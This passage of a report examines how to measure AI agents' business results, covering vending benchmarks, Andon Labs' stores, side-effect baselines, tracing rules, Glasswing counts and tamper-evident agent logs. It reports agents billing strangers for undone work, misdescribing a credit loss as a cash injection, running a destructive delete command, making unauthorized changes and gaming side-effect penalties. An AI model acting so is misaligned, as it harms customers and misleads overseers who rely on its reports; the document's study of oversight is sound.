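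It is less clear whether the score accounts for the cost of running the model. *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, a summary of the benchmark, reports that the agents' instructions include a charge of $100 per million output tokens. If the simulation deducts this charge, the score already includes a model cost, but at the same rate for every model, even though real prices differ. A simulated year costs $104 in real fees with GPT-6 Sol, $476 with Opus 5.5 and $810 with GPT-6 Astra. Astra beat Sol by $1,087, and subtracting these fees would cut that lead to $381.

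A final balance also shows little about why an agent did well. *AutoVend* (2026), another vending benchmark, makes this point about final outcomes in general and lists newer tests that trace gains and losses to particular actions.

### Winning by selling nothing

Andon Labs used profit to rank agents with real businesses in Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*. Three models each started five businesses, with $1,000 for each one. According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, the businesses launched on November 30, 2026, and had their own bank accounts, debit cards and websites. All 15 lost money:

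| Model | Sales | Total loss | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $447 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $1,013 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $1,282 | $256 |

Astra came first without selling anything, but a ranking by number of sales would put it last and Claude first. 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026) reports revenue of $698. It also reports that Astra had calculated that doing nothing would be the most profitable choice, a conclusion Andon Labs attributed more to pessimism than to data.

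Over such a short period, profit depends mostly on how little an agent spends. Faisal notes that Astra spent only $65 per business on advertising. If Claude's websites and advertisements bring in customers the following month, the ranking doesn't count those sales. A longer test would show whether Claude's spending earned back its cost.

Recording sales too early overstates an agent's results. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven agents each got $300, a computer and 72 hours to make as much money as possible. An agent using Qwen 3.8 billed strangers more than $12,000 for work it hadn't done. Counting each invoice as a sale would have put its revenue above $12,000, but none of the seven agents earned any revenue.

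### Andon Market and the meaning of profit

Andon Market, a store in San Francisco, opened in April 2026 with an agent called Luna as its manager. According to the broadcaster Komando's *World's first AI store manager*, Luna received $100,000 and used it to sign a lease, negotiate with suppliers and hire human staff.

Even someone who doesn't count the owner's $100,000 as income could call a store like this profitable in more than one sense. Suppose that in one month a store sells goods for $12,000 that cost it $6,000. It pays $7,000 in wages and $5,000 in rent, and it has $24,000 of furniture and fittings that will last two years:

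| Costs included | Monthly result |
|---|---|
| Goods sold | +$6,000 |
| Goods sold and wages | −$1,000 |
| Goods sold, wages and rent | −$6,000 |
| Goods sold, wages, rent and one month's wear on the fittings | −$7,000 |

A founder could truthfully report a profit on goods while the store was using up its starting money. The same store would look even worse if the owner counted all $24,000 of fittings as a cost in the month of purchase.

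By September 2026, reports described losses at Andon Market. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) carried an account of a reporter's visit under a headline that described the store as "losing money fast". Schäfer also reported losses in *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco*, but found that the employees were happy. To judge Luna's decisions, the owner would need to know whether the store sells too few items to cover its rent and wages, which more customers would help fix, or loses money on each item, which more customers would make worse.

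The store may also bring Andon Labs publicity whose value doesn't appear on a bank statement. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose for the store except marketing the company, and acknowledges that his own article adds to the publicity. If the boundary includes all of Andon Labs, some of the store's losses may count as advertising spending.

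Tuutti (2026) reports in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* that Andon Labs' café in Stockholm makes fewer than ten sales on most days. On many of those days, running Mona, the agent in charge, costs at least as much as the day's revenue, so the café would make no profit even if its coffee, rent and staff were free.

### Costs that the measures leave out

| Measure | Costs it leaves out | Published amounts |
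|---|---|---|
| First Vending-Bench: net worth | Running the model, physical labor, and any fall in the value of unsold goods | About 25 million tokens for most runs |
| Vending-Bench 2: bank balance | Physical labor, refused refunds, unpaid debts to suppliers, and the model's actual price | $104 to $810 per run for the model |
| Project Vend: net value and profit | Free advice from Andon Labs, and probably the time staff spent getting the agents out of trouble | None |
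| Real vending machines: total sales | All costs | None |
| Bottleneck Labs: money lost | Time wasted by people outside the business | 2,797 spam emails, with no estimate of their cost |

The second-to-last row comes from Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), which covers seven machines in company offices. It reports total sales of more than $14,000, but none of the agents had made a meaningful profit, even though Andon Labs' staff regularly stepped in to help.

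Labor could make a large difference to the simulated results. If someone visited a vending machine twice a week and charged $20 each time, a year's visits would cost $2,080. That is more than a fifth of Fable 5.2's final balance, and almost as much as the highest average score in the first Vending-Bench.

Model usage can cost more than everything else combined. The seven agents that Bottleneck Labs tested spent about $360 on real-world purchases and about $2,800 on model usage. Leaving out the cost of model usage would have cut the reported loss by almost 90%.

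Goods an agent gives away are easy to miss because the money left the account when the agent bought them. According to Slashdot, an earlier vending machine went bankrupt after *Wall Street Journal* journalists talked its agent into giving away all its stock.

Store credit is even more misleading, because it can look like income. In one case from the Andon Labs safety report, an agent sold a customer $50,000 of credit for $1,000, then let the customer pay the $1,000 out of that credit. After this payment and some other orders, $48,987 of credit was outstanding. In a later message to Andon Labs, the agent described the $1,000 as a "major cash injection".

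Andon Labs puts the loss at $49,000, which assumes that the customer would spend all the credit and that each dollar of it would cost the business a dollar. If goods cost the shop 70 cents per dollar of selling price, honoring the remaining credit would cost about $34,300. If the shop canceled the credit, as the agent eventually did with other orders from the same promotion, the cost could be close to zero. The bank balance would be the same in all three cases until the customer started spending the credit.

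## How much of the change was the agent's doing

Even if a shop's accounts include every cost and debt, they don't show how much of the result came from the agent. To judge that, an overseer has to compare the outcome with a baseline, such as the starting state or what would have happened without the agent. The same outcome can be a gain relative to one baseline and a loss relative to another.

### Three baselines for one portfolio

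Suppose an owner has $100,000, half in a fund that tracks the stock market and half in cash that earns no interest. An agent manages the money for a year. The market rises 10%, the portfolio rises 8%, and the owner neither adds nor withdraws money.

| Baseline | Value at the end of the year | Agent's contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | $100,000 | +$8,000 |
| Doing nothing | $105,000 | +$3,000 |
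| Competent substitute, with everything in the market fund | $110,000 | −$2,000 |

The first row is the net effect. It requires no guesswork, but it counts a rise in the market as the agent's doing. If the market had fallen 10% and the portfolio 8%, every sign in the last column would be reversed, and the agent would look good only against the substitute baseline.

The result of doing nothing depends on what the owner already held. It would have been $100,000 if all the money had been in cash, and the same as the substitute's result if it had all been in the fund.

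The substitute is the hardest baseline to choose. An agent that kept 80% in the fund and 20% in cash would also have gained 8%, with less risk than an owner who had everything in the market. If the owner had asked for that level of risk, the fair substitute would have ended with $108,000, and the agent would have contributed nothing. A trading desk would attribute the whole $8,000 to price moves, which wouldn't show whether the agent had chosen its holdings well.

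An owner who is deciding whether to keep the agent should compare it with a realistic replacement. If the owner suspects the agent did damage, it makes more sense to ask what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. Either comparison requires estimating events that never happened, which is difficult in a case like Project Vend, where the model, tools and instructions changed over the same period.

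### Baselines in research on side effects

AI researchers met this problem when they tried to train agents not to cause unnecessary damage, such as breaking a vase on the way across a room. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtracted a penalty from the agent's reward:

*total reward = task reward − β × deviation from the baseline*

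The number β sets how heavily side effects count. They compared three baselines:

- The starting state is the world as it was when the agent began.
- The inaction baseline is the world as it would be now if the agent had done nothing the whole time.
- The stepwise inaction baseline is the world as it would be if the agent had done nothing instead of its latest action.

Researchers tested several penalties on simple simulated grids. In one, a conveyor belt carried sushi to a hungry person. Eating the sushi is irreversible, so most penalties based on the starting state led the agent to take it off the belt. The researchers call this interference.

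In another test, the agent earned a reward for rescuing a vase from a belt before it fell and broke. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so the inaction baseline counted an intact vase as a deviation. Under several versions of the penalty, the agent collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt. The stepwise baseline avoided both problems because it penalized each change only once, when the agent made it.

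The researchers also needed a way to measure deviation from the baseline. One option was to measure how hard it would be to return to the baseline, but that gives the same maximum penalty for breaking one vase or a hundred. Their alternative, relative reachability, measures how much harder each possible state is to reach than it would have been from the baseline, then averages the results. Breaking more vases makes more states unreachable, so the penalty grows. Relative reachability is impractical to calculate exactly outside very small worlds.

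The stepwise baseline can miss harm when doing nothing would be worse. If an agent is driving on a winding road, doing nothing at any moment would cause a crash, so the agent isn't penalized for spilling coffee in the car. Similarly, if a trading agent is halfway through a risky set of trades, stopping might be so costly that almost any next trade looks good by comparison.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, recommended running the baseline from the start of the task. In their example, an agent opens a door to go to a store, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door behind it. Once the door is open, the stepwise baseline already includes the broken vase, so the agent gains nothing by closing the door. In a baseline run from the start, the agent never leaves the house and the vase stays intact.

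The 2020 paper also replaces the penalty with a reward for keeping future tasks possible, counting only those that would have been possible by default. It proves that this change removes the agent's incentive to interfere in worlds without chance events. The default is meant to be what would happen anyway, even if that is bad. The paper leaves open how to choose the default and notes that "doing nothing" can be hard to define.

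Some recent tests avoid having to estimate how much of the change was the agent's doing. Pysklo and colleagues used replicas of office software in which no one else changes the data, so the starting state is a good stand-in for what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) instead compares each change an agent makes with a list of changes the user authorized. For example, a request to reply to a customer doesn't authorize a comment on a linked internal ticket.

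Across 11 models and 201 tasks, 15.2% of all runs included an unauthorized change, as did 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal. Many of these changes came from ambiguous requests, where the agent was supposed to ask before changing anything. Excluding those tasks, 4.1% of successful runs included an unauthorized change. The test measured whether the agent stayed within its authority and did not measure how much harm it did.

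### When the agent's money is mixed with other money

If an agent spends from a shared account, an overseer may know the total loss but not whose loss it is. Suppose a shop's agent uses a bank account that holds money from both the shop and the company that operates the agent. The shop deposits $600 on Monday, and the operator deposits $400 on Tuesday. On Wednesday the agent spends $800 on goods that turn out to be worthless, which leaves $200. On Thursday the operator deposits another $600, so the account holds $800.

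| Rule | Shop's share | Operator's share |
|---|---|---|
| First in, first out | $0 | $800 |
| Proportional sharing at each withdrawal | $120 | $680 |
| Proportional sharing once, at the end | $300 | $500 |
| Lowest intermediate balance | $200 | $600 |

The first-in-first-out rule comes from *Clayton's Case* (1816), an English dispute over a current account at a failed bank. Under this rule, the oldest deposit is spent first, so the agent spent all $600 of the shop's money and $200 of the operator's.

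The shop owned 60% of the account when the agent made its purchase, so under proportional sharing it owns 60% of the $200 that was left, or $120. A court can also wait until the end and divide the final balance in proportion to each party's total deposits. The shop put in $600 of the $1,600, so it gets three eighths of the $800, or $300. The second version is simpler, but it gives the shop part of a deposit that the operator made after the loss.

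In *Barlow Clowes International v Vaughan* (1992), which concerned thousands of investors in a failed scheme, the English Court of Appeal chose to divide the remaining money once, at the end. A first-in, first-out rule would have favored the people who invested last, and tracing every withdrawal would have been complicated and expensive.

The last row combines two rules. In *Re Hallett's Estate* (1880), the court presumed that someone who mixes another person's money with their own spends their own first. The operator's $400 therefore goes first, followed by $400 of the shop's money, which leaves the shop $200. In *James Roscoe (Bolton) Ltd v Winder* (1915), the court held that later deposits don't normally restore what was lost. The balance there had fallen to about £26 before rising to about £358, and the claimant could recover only the £26 from the account. The shop's claim is likewise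 limited to $200, the lowest balance since its deposit, unless the operator meant Thursday's deposit to replace the shop's money.

The presumption in *Hallett* makes sense when the operator was responsible for mixing the money, but it is harder to justify between two innocent customers. In *Cunningham v. Brown* (1924), a case about Charles Ponzi's fraud, the US Supreme Court refused to use the presumption to favor some victims over others.

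The presumption also may not apply when the spending turns out well. In *Re Oatway* (1903), a trustee bought shares from a mixed account and then wasted the rest. The court let the beneficiaries claim the shares, although the presumption in *Hallett* would have treated them as bought with the trustee's own money. If the agent's $800 purchase had doubled in value, the shop would similarly want to claim the goods instead of the cash.

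Bank records can't show which rule is right, because a bank balance is a single debt that the bank owes, and the dollars in it can't be told apart. The rules also don't measure the agent's performance, since it lost $800 in every row of the table.

### When several agents or people act together

The agent that carries out an action may not be the one that caused it. Nian and colleagues note that a log may not show who delegated the task. Even a full log may not make clear whom to blame.

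Suppose a forecasting agent predicts that a shop will sell 500 candles next month, although past sales suggest 50. A purchasing agent orders 500, and the supplier won't take them back. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), a benchmark for tracing failures in teams of agents, attributes a failure to the agent that acts when it becomes inevitable. Here, that is the purchasing agent, because it could have checked the forecast before ordering.

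*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) looks for steps whose correction would have prevented the failure. Here, correcting either the forecast or the order would have prevented it. When several steps qualify, the paper follows the convention of choosing the earliest, so it would attribute this failure to the forecasting agent. This gives researchers a single answer to score against, but an owner could prevent a repeat by fixing either step.

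People can also be part of the cause. The deletion of Alexey Grigorev's course platform required both a state file he had left on an old computer and an agent that ran a "destroy" command with it.

*Causal Agent Replay* (2026) tests possible causes by having the agent choose again at one step, letting the run continue, and measuring how much the outcomes change over repeated tries. This could miss a consistent mistake. If the forecasting agent predicts 500 almost every time, repeating its step will change little, even though a correct forecast would have prevented the loss. A replay also needs a realistic copy of the outside world, including the supplier. Outside systems can be at fault too, and *CausalLoss-Fin* (2026) attributes a financial agent's losses to both its decisions and infrastructure faults.

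Even if an overseer knew the outcome for every combination of agents, their individual contributions might not add up to the total. Suppose one agent buys extra stock and another buys advertising:

| Agents at work | Profit |
|---|---|
| Neither | $0 |
| Stock agent only | $100 |
| Advertising agent only | −$100 |
| Both | $400 |

Removing the stock agent from the pair would lower profit by $500, and removing the advertising agent would lower it by $300. These reductions add up to $800, twice the actual profit of $400, because each agent makes the other more useful.

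Contributions can also add up to less than the total change. If two agents both cancel the same valuable order, and one cancellation would have been enough, removing either agent leaves the loss unchanged, so each appears to have caused none of it.

The Shapley value makes the contributions add up to the total by averaging each agent's contribution over every order in which the agents could join. Flaig and Junike use it this way for share prices and exchange rates. The stock agent adds $100 if it joins first and $500 if it joins second, for an average of $300. The advertising agent averages $100, and the two add up to $400. This is a reasonable way to share a bonus, but the advertising agent did not earn $100 in any of the four situations. The method also needs the result for every combination of agents. Ten agents have 1,024 combinations, and an overseer will normally have seen only one.

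### Counting software flaws instead of money

The same questions arise when an agent's output is not money. In Project Glasswing, which began in April 2026, Anthropic gives security researchers access to its models to find flaws in software. It also uses the models to search open-source projects, and reports what they find to the maintainers, the people who look after the code. Anthropic (2026) publishes the totals on a dashboard. Its glossary, Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), defines most of them. On November 2, 2026, they were:

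| Count | Number | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 | Distinct crashes or suspected flaws, before any checking |
| Reviewed | 6,376 | Candidates that outside security firms checked |
| Confirmed | 6,009 | Reviewed candidates that the firms judged real |
| Reported | 5,087 | Findings sent to maintainers, including 3,225 that Anthropic sent directly |
| Patched | 629 | Reported flaws for which a fix appeared after the report |

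Not every finding goes through these steps in sequence. The 3,225 direct reports did not get the same independent check and may include false alarms. Anthropic's 94.2% success rate is 6,009 divided by 6,376, so it doesn't apply to the other 31,590 candidates. It also counts flaws that someone had already reported or that maintainers may decide not to fix.

Anthropic also keeps a public ledger of findings that it has reported or plans to report. The security company VulnCheck reviewed the ledger in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). According to Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026), VulnCheck found 217 entries marked fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers. Another 193 were awaiting a report, 1,654 were duplicates, and Anthropic had withdrawn 419. Poireault describes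 the 5,276 entries that were neither duplicates nor withdrawn as validated, but they appear to include direct reports that no outside firm had checked.

The 217 is much lower than the dashboard's 629. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) treats the 217 as a subset of the 629 and argues that VulnCheck's choice makes the program look worse. The glossary doesn't define "fixed", but one explanation for the gap is that the ledger uses the word only once a flaw's details are public. This would fit with *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), which could count the projects affected by the fixed entries in September, because the ledger names a project only after the disclosure period ends.

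The choice of count also affects the trend. VulnCheck's November review reports only 15 more fixes since September, when the ledger showed 202. Garrity quoted a dashboard figure of 421 in September, and by that measure there were 208 more.

The review's other criticisms are better supported. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had judged that 19 of 34 published reports were not vulnerabilities and that six were minor. They had yet to assess the other nine. Claude also tends to overrate severity. Among the findings in the September ledger that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way.

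Anthropic had not responded to Poireault's request for comment when the article appeared on November 11. Its pages address some of the criticism without mentioning the review. According to the dashboard, patches measure impact more reliably than confirmed flaws, but they are a lagging measure because they take a long time to create. In October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) attributed the backlog to a shortage of people to check findings.

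A week after the review, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) announced shorter deadlines. For reports sent on or after January 1, 2027, maintainers will have 30 days instead of 90 before Anthropic publishes a serious flaw. Anthropic also said it would publish overdue reports of serious flaws after giving maintainers 30 more days.

None of these counts measures how many flaws would have remained without Claude. The dashboard counts any patch that came after the report, even if the maintainer never replied, so some maintainers may have found the flaw themselves. Garrity identified 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. Anthropic says that if one model can find a flaw, another is increasingly likely to find it too. An early report can still be valuable even if someone else would have found the flaw later, because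 attackers have less time to use the flaw.

The dashboard also leaves out flaws that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco find and fix in their own software, as Cornelißen points out. For the flaws it does include, Claude's search, any outside review and the maintainer's work may all have been necessary for the patch, in which case each could be given full credit for it.

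## What records a complete account needs

An auditor can check a record in two directions. To test existence, or whether the recorded events happened, the auditor starts from an entry and looks for evidence. To test completeness, or whether everything that happened is in the record, the auditor starts from evidence, such as a supplier's bill, and looks for an entry.

The gift shop's books, which showed a gain of $195, would pass the first test. An auditor could match the two purchases to invoices, the 15 sales to card payments and the assembly to the baskets, and find nothing wrong. The books would still overstate the result by $250 because they have no entries for the broken candles or the unpaid advertising, and checking the existing entries more carefully wouldn't reveal either.

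It also matters which records the auditor starts from. The bank statement shows neither missing event, because no cash changed hands. The auditor would have to start from the advertising firm's bill to find the debt, and from a count of the stock on the shelf to find the breakage.

### What auditing standards require

*AS 1105: Audit Evidence*, a standard from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of US listed companies, treats existence and completeness as separate claims for an auditor to test. The international standard *ISA 500 Audit Evidence* uses debts as an example. An auditor can examine the recorded debts to check whether they are overstated, but finding missing debts requires other records, such as later payments, unpaid invoices and suppliers' statements.

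Auditors can also question outside parties directly, which is called confirmation. The PCAOB's *AS 2310: The Auditor's Use of Confirmation*, which applies to financial years ending on or after June 15, 2025, generally requires outside evidence of a company's cash and of what its customers owe. The auditor has to choose the questions, send them and receive the answers directly, or else read the outside party's own records. Applied to an agent, the same rule would exclude a bank balance that the agent copied into a report, or a supplier's reply that arrived in an inbox the agent can edit.

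Confirmation can still miss a debt if the auditor writes only to firms that appear as creditors in the shop's books, because the advertising firm won't be among them. A better list would include every business the agent has dealt with, even those the shop supposedly owes nothing.

### A specification for the gift shop

A complete account needs eight things, and leaving out any one of them can give the gift shop's owner a wrong figure. The correct net effect on the shop alone, with goods valued at cost, is minus $55.

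| Requirement | What to record | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Stated boundary | Whose assets, debts and costs count, and all transfers to or from the owner | −$85, if someone adds $30 of computing that the owner pays for separately |
| Opening and closing counts | Everything owned and owed at both dates, counted and not calculated | −$5, if nobody counts the shelf at the end |
| Typed events with quantities | What each event used up, produced or moved, in physical units | −$42.50, if nobody records how many candles went into the baskets |
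| Debts and commitments | Unpaid bills, and promises that neither side has fulfilled | +$145, without the advertising bill |
| Valuation rule, fixed in advance | Which price applies to each asset, and when to reduce it | −$185, −$55 or +$10, depending on the rule someone picks afterward |
| Outside records | Bank, supplier and customer records, and counts by someone other than the agent | +$195, the figure in the agent's own books |
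| Numbered entries | A number for each event, and the last number used | −$90, if someone mistakes an unrecorded sale for a deposit by the owner |
| Tolerance for the unexplained remainder | The largest gap that the owner will accept without an investigation | +$195, if the owner decides afterward that a $250 gap is acceptable |

The minus $5 comes from calculating the closing stock instead of counting it, which leaves the five broken candles, worth $50, among the shop's assets.

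The figure of minus $42.50 appears even though someone has counted the shelf correctly. Without an entry for the assembly, a bookkeeper might charge all 45 missing candles to the baskets, so the recorded cost of the five unsold baskets would include $12.50 for broken candles. To prevent this, the account needs an entry that links the 20 baskets to the 40 candles and 20 sets of packaging they contain.

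The account should list commitments separately from debts, because most commitments will never cause a loss. The owner should still see them, since the minus $55 would not show that the agent had accepted a large order below cost.

A valuation rule has to specify when and how a value changes, as well as whether to use cost or market value. For example, the owner could decide at the start that the shop will value baskets at cost, and will reduce that value to their expected selling price, less selling costs, if none sell for 30 days. This might not be the best rule, but because it was set at the start, neither the agent nor the owner could change it after seeing which version gives the better result.

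The tolerance should also come first, and it should be zero for cash and candles, which someone can count exactly.

### Numbering the entries

With every event numbered, the gift shop's record would look like this:

| Number | Type | Change | Evidence the agent doesn't control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Opening position | $1,000 | Bank statement |
| 2 | Purchase | −$600, +60 candles | Bank statement, supplier's invoice |
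| 3 | Purchase | −$40, +20 sets of packaging | Bank statement, supplier's invoice |
| 4 | Conversion | −40 candles, −20 sets of packaging, +20 baskets | Shelf count |
| 5 to 19 | Sales | −15 baskets, +$525 | Payment processor |
| 20 | Loss | −5 candles | Shelf count |
| 21 | New debt | +$200 owed | Advertising firm's statement |

Suppose entry 12, a sale for $35, is missing. The bank received $525, but the remaining sales add up to $490. The jump in entry numbers from 11 to 13 suggests a missing entry, and the payment processor can supply the details. Without entry numbers, an overseer might guess that the owner had put in the extra $35 and subtract it from the result, which gives minus $90.

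A gap in the numbers reveals a missing entry only if the agent can't renumber the entries to close it. A missing final entry leaves no gap, so someone has to note separately that the last number was 21. An event that never received a number also leaves no gap. If the agent never entered the advertising, the record would stop at 20.

Numbers that outsiders issue can help with that last problem. If the advertising firm numbers the shop's orders and the latest is order 3, the shop should have three orders on file. No outsider numbers conversions or losses, so the shelf count is the only independent evidence of them.

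### How a tamper-evident log works

Someone could also alter or delete an entry after the recorder has saved it. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, describe a system that makes such changes detectable. It builds on hashes, the short fingerprints that change whenever the underlying data does, and works as follows:

1. The recorder writes each event in a fixed format. Its fields cover the action the agent proposed, the policy check, any human approval, the command that ran, what changed, the information the agent had used, the software versions, and who had delegated the task.
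2. It adds the hash of the previous entry to the new one, which links the entries in a chain.
3. After every 100 entries, it combines their hashes in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and so on until a single hash is left. This structure is called a Merkle tree, and the last hash is its root.
4. It combines the root with the hash it published for the previous batch:

   *published hash = hash of (this batch's root, previous published hash)*

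5. It posts the result to a public blockchain. The post contains no details of the events.

If someone changes the candle purchase in entry 2 from $600 to $500, the hash of entry 2 no longer matches the copy in entry 3. They could recalculate entry 3, but then its hash wouldn't match the copy in entry 4, and so on to the end of the batch. Even if they rewrote the whole batch, they couldn't change the hash on the blockchain.

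The tree lets an auditor check one entry without seeing the others. In a batch of eight, an auditor who has entry 2 can recalculate the root with three more hashes: one for entry 1, one for entries 3 and 4 together, and one for entries 5 to 8 together. A batch of 100 requires only seven hashes.

Bindschaedler and colleagues tampered with a log of 10,000 entries at ten positions. The chain alone revealed edits and deletions at nine of them but missed those at the last entry, because no later entry held a copy of its hash. Adding the tree revealed those too. Publishing the hashes was necessary to catch someone who showed two versions of the log to different people, since each version was consistent on its own.

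The detection rate rises above nine out of ten for longer logs, because only one entry is exposed in this way, even in a log of 10,000. In *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, Tallam (2026) deleted one randomly chosen record in each of 2,000 trials. A hash chain alone detected 88.2% of the deletions, and adding a regular signed statement of the chain's latest hash raised this to 100%.

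A digital signature adds evidence of who wrote an entry. The writer creates it with a secret key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. But an agent that holds the secret key can also sign false entries, so a separate recorder with its own key gives stronger evidence.

### Why an intact log can still be incomplete

If the agent's recorder never received the advertising order, the shop's log would still pass every one of these checks. Each entry would match the next and the root would match the blockchain, but the $200 debt would be missing. Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge this limit and list completeness as an "explicit non-goal". Their recorder records only actions that pass through it, so if an agent reaches the advertising firm by another route, the log has no entry to protect. The recorder also misses events that don't pass through any software, such as a candle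 falling off a shelf.

The protection also begins only when the recorder publishes a batch. Until then, someone who controls the computer can rewrite the batch. At one event per second and 100 events per batch, an event can remain open to rewriting for up to 100 seconds. After a break-in, new entries may be false when they are written, and the chain will preserve them just as it does true ones.

Special hardware could narrow the gap. Some processors can run a program in a protected area and produce a signed statement of exactly which program is running. If every tool call has to pass through such a program, an outsider can check that nobody has switched off the recording. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave this for future work and note that a stolen key could still defeat it. The hardware would make a purchase less likely to be missing from the record, but the shop would still need to count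 its candles.

### Whether partial records can limit what happened

Tallam argues that an incomplete set of records can still be useful because it narrows down what an agent could have done. In Tallam's design for companies, one component rules on every action before it goes ahead, and the company's existing network, identity, device and data controls carry out the ruling. Each decision produces a record of the ruling, who had delegated the authority, and which other records are related. An auditor with only some of the records works out a set of possible actions, which must contain everything the agent did and must never grow when another record is found.

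Suppose the gift shop's agent made three spending decisions. The auditor has records of two, for $600 and $40. They refer to a third decision whose record is missing, but another record shows that the agent could commit no more than $250 at that point. The agent therefore committed between $640 and $890 in total. If the auditor then finds the missing record, which is for a $200 advertising order, the total is $840.

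The upper limit holds only if every spending decision produces a record, auditors can tell from the surviving records how many are missing, and the controls enforce the $250 limit. If the agent could also place orders through a website that the controls don't cover, the true total could be any amount. Tallam calls the records "complete by construction", so the argument applies to records that existed and then became unavailable, but not to events that nobody recorded. An auditor usually can't tell from the surviving records whether a missing record was lost or never made.

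Tallam tested the idea on 1,000 simulated workflows. The set of possible actions contained the true ones every time. However, Tallam reports that the set never shrank as more records were added, while the definition requires that it never grow, so it is unclear whether the tests confirm the second condition. The agent and the controls were also simulated, so the tests couldn't show whether real actions would get around real controls. Both conditions are easy to meet, since an auditor who always concluded that the agent could have done anything would satisfy them. An owner needs to know how narrow the range of possibilities is, which Tallam proposes to measure but does not include in the results.

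A limit on the agent's actions isn't enough to work out the shop's net effect, because even a perfect list of rulings wouldn't limit how many candles could have broken.

### Proposed formats for agent records

Most proposals for agent records focus on who did what and with whose permission. The companion report to the 2026 Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities, makes auditability one of ten principles for managing agents (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026). Under this principle, developers should log inputs, tool calls, parameters, outputs, outcomes and reasoning. Businesses that use the agents should protect those logs from tampering, and whoever coordinates several agents should keep their records consistent.

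In the gift shop, a log like this would cover purchases and sales well, because the parameters include quantities and prices. But the principle is about reconstructing decisions and actions, and it includes nothing like a shelf count, a list of debts or a valuation rule.

Two drafts submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, go into more detail. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a format in which every entry identifies the previous one and contains its hash. If the recorder crashes, it has to add an entry about the gap when it restarts. The final entry should give the total number of entries. These rules serve much of the same purpose as the gift shop's numbering, as long as the recorder sees the event.

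The format is much weaker on quantities. To protect privacy, it stores only a hash of each tool call's parameters. An auditor who already has the supplier's invoice might be able to confirm that it matches, but can't read the 60 candles or the $600 from the log. In Sharif's example of a £500 transfer, the amount is readable only in an optional estimated-cost field attached to the approval decision, not in the entry for the payment itself.

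For high-risk systems, the August version of the draft also requires an entry before any payment, with another expected afterward. If a reply gets lost, the first entry without a second shows that the order's outcome is unknown. But an overseer who adds up both entries would count the shop's $600 of candles as $1,200, so the second entry should refer to the first.

*An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) comes closer to the auditor's idea of an outside record. It proposes that the user, the agent and each outside service keep their own records, linked by a shared identifier. The supplier's record shows the order the supplier received, whatever the agent reported. An auditor could therefore test whether the agent's records are complete by checking them for entries that match the supplier's.

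The test works only if the supplier takes part. Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that their design can't handle a service that refuses to record what happened, or collusion among everyone involved. Their sample entry for an action names the service and the operation but has no field for a quantity or price. A shop could add such fields, and would need them to use the records for accounting.

Both drafts are the work of individuals, not official standards, and will expire in early 2027 unless someone replaces them. In July 2026, the IETF declined Kühlewind's (2026) request for a session on the subject, *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*.

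### Legal duties in Europe and the United States

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. According to Bengio and colleagues, the logs are meant to help identify new risks, monitor the system after its release and oversee its operation. Logs kept for these purposes need to record what the system did, but that may be far from a full account of what it gained or lost.

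Sharif expected the duty to apply from August 2026, but the EU has since postponed it. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), the duties for high-risk systems now start on December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028. A gift shop's purchasing agent would probably not count as high-risk, since the category mostly covers uses such as hiring, credit scoring and safety equipment.

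In the United States, six large AI and technology companies have agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026, and minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027 (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, December 2026). The commitments are voluntary and concern the companies' own safety arrangements. Until the standards appear, nobody can say whether they will cover the records of agents that customers use.

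An owner who wants a complete account therefore can't rely on either set of rules to produce one. Ordinary bookkeeping and tax law will often help more, because a business has to keep its invoices and count its stock whether or not an agent runs it.

### Storage, counting and cost

Keeping the log takes little storage space or time. Sharif estimates that a busy agent with 10,000 entries a day would produce 3.6 to 7.2 gigabytes a year before compression, which would reduce that by a factor of five to ten. The estimate excludes full inputs and outputs, which the format requires a business to store elsewhere if it wants to keep them. In tests by Bindschaedler and colleagues, an entry took up 512 bytes, compared with 272 for a plain log. Recording it took about 0.048 milliseconds, while Aegis needed a few milliseconds to check and record a tool call.

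Publishing the hashes can be cheap or expensive, depending on where and how often the recorder does it. For 100,000 events, Bindschaedler and colleagues calculated these costs:

| Events per batch | Time exposed, at one event a second | Cost on Ethereum | Cost on a cheaper network built on Ethereum |
|---|---|---|---|
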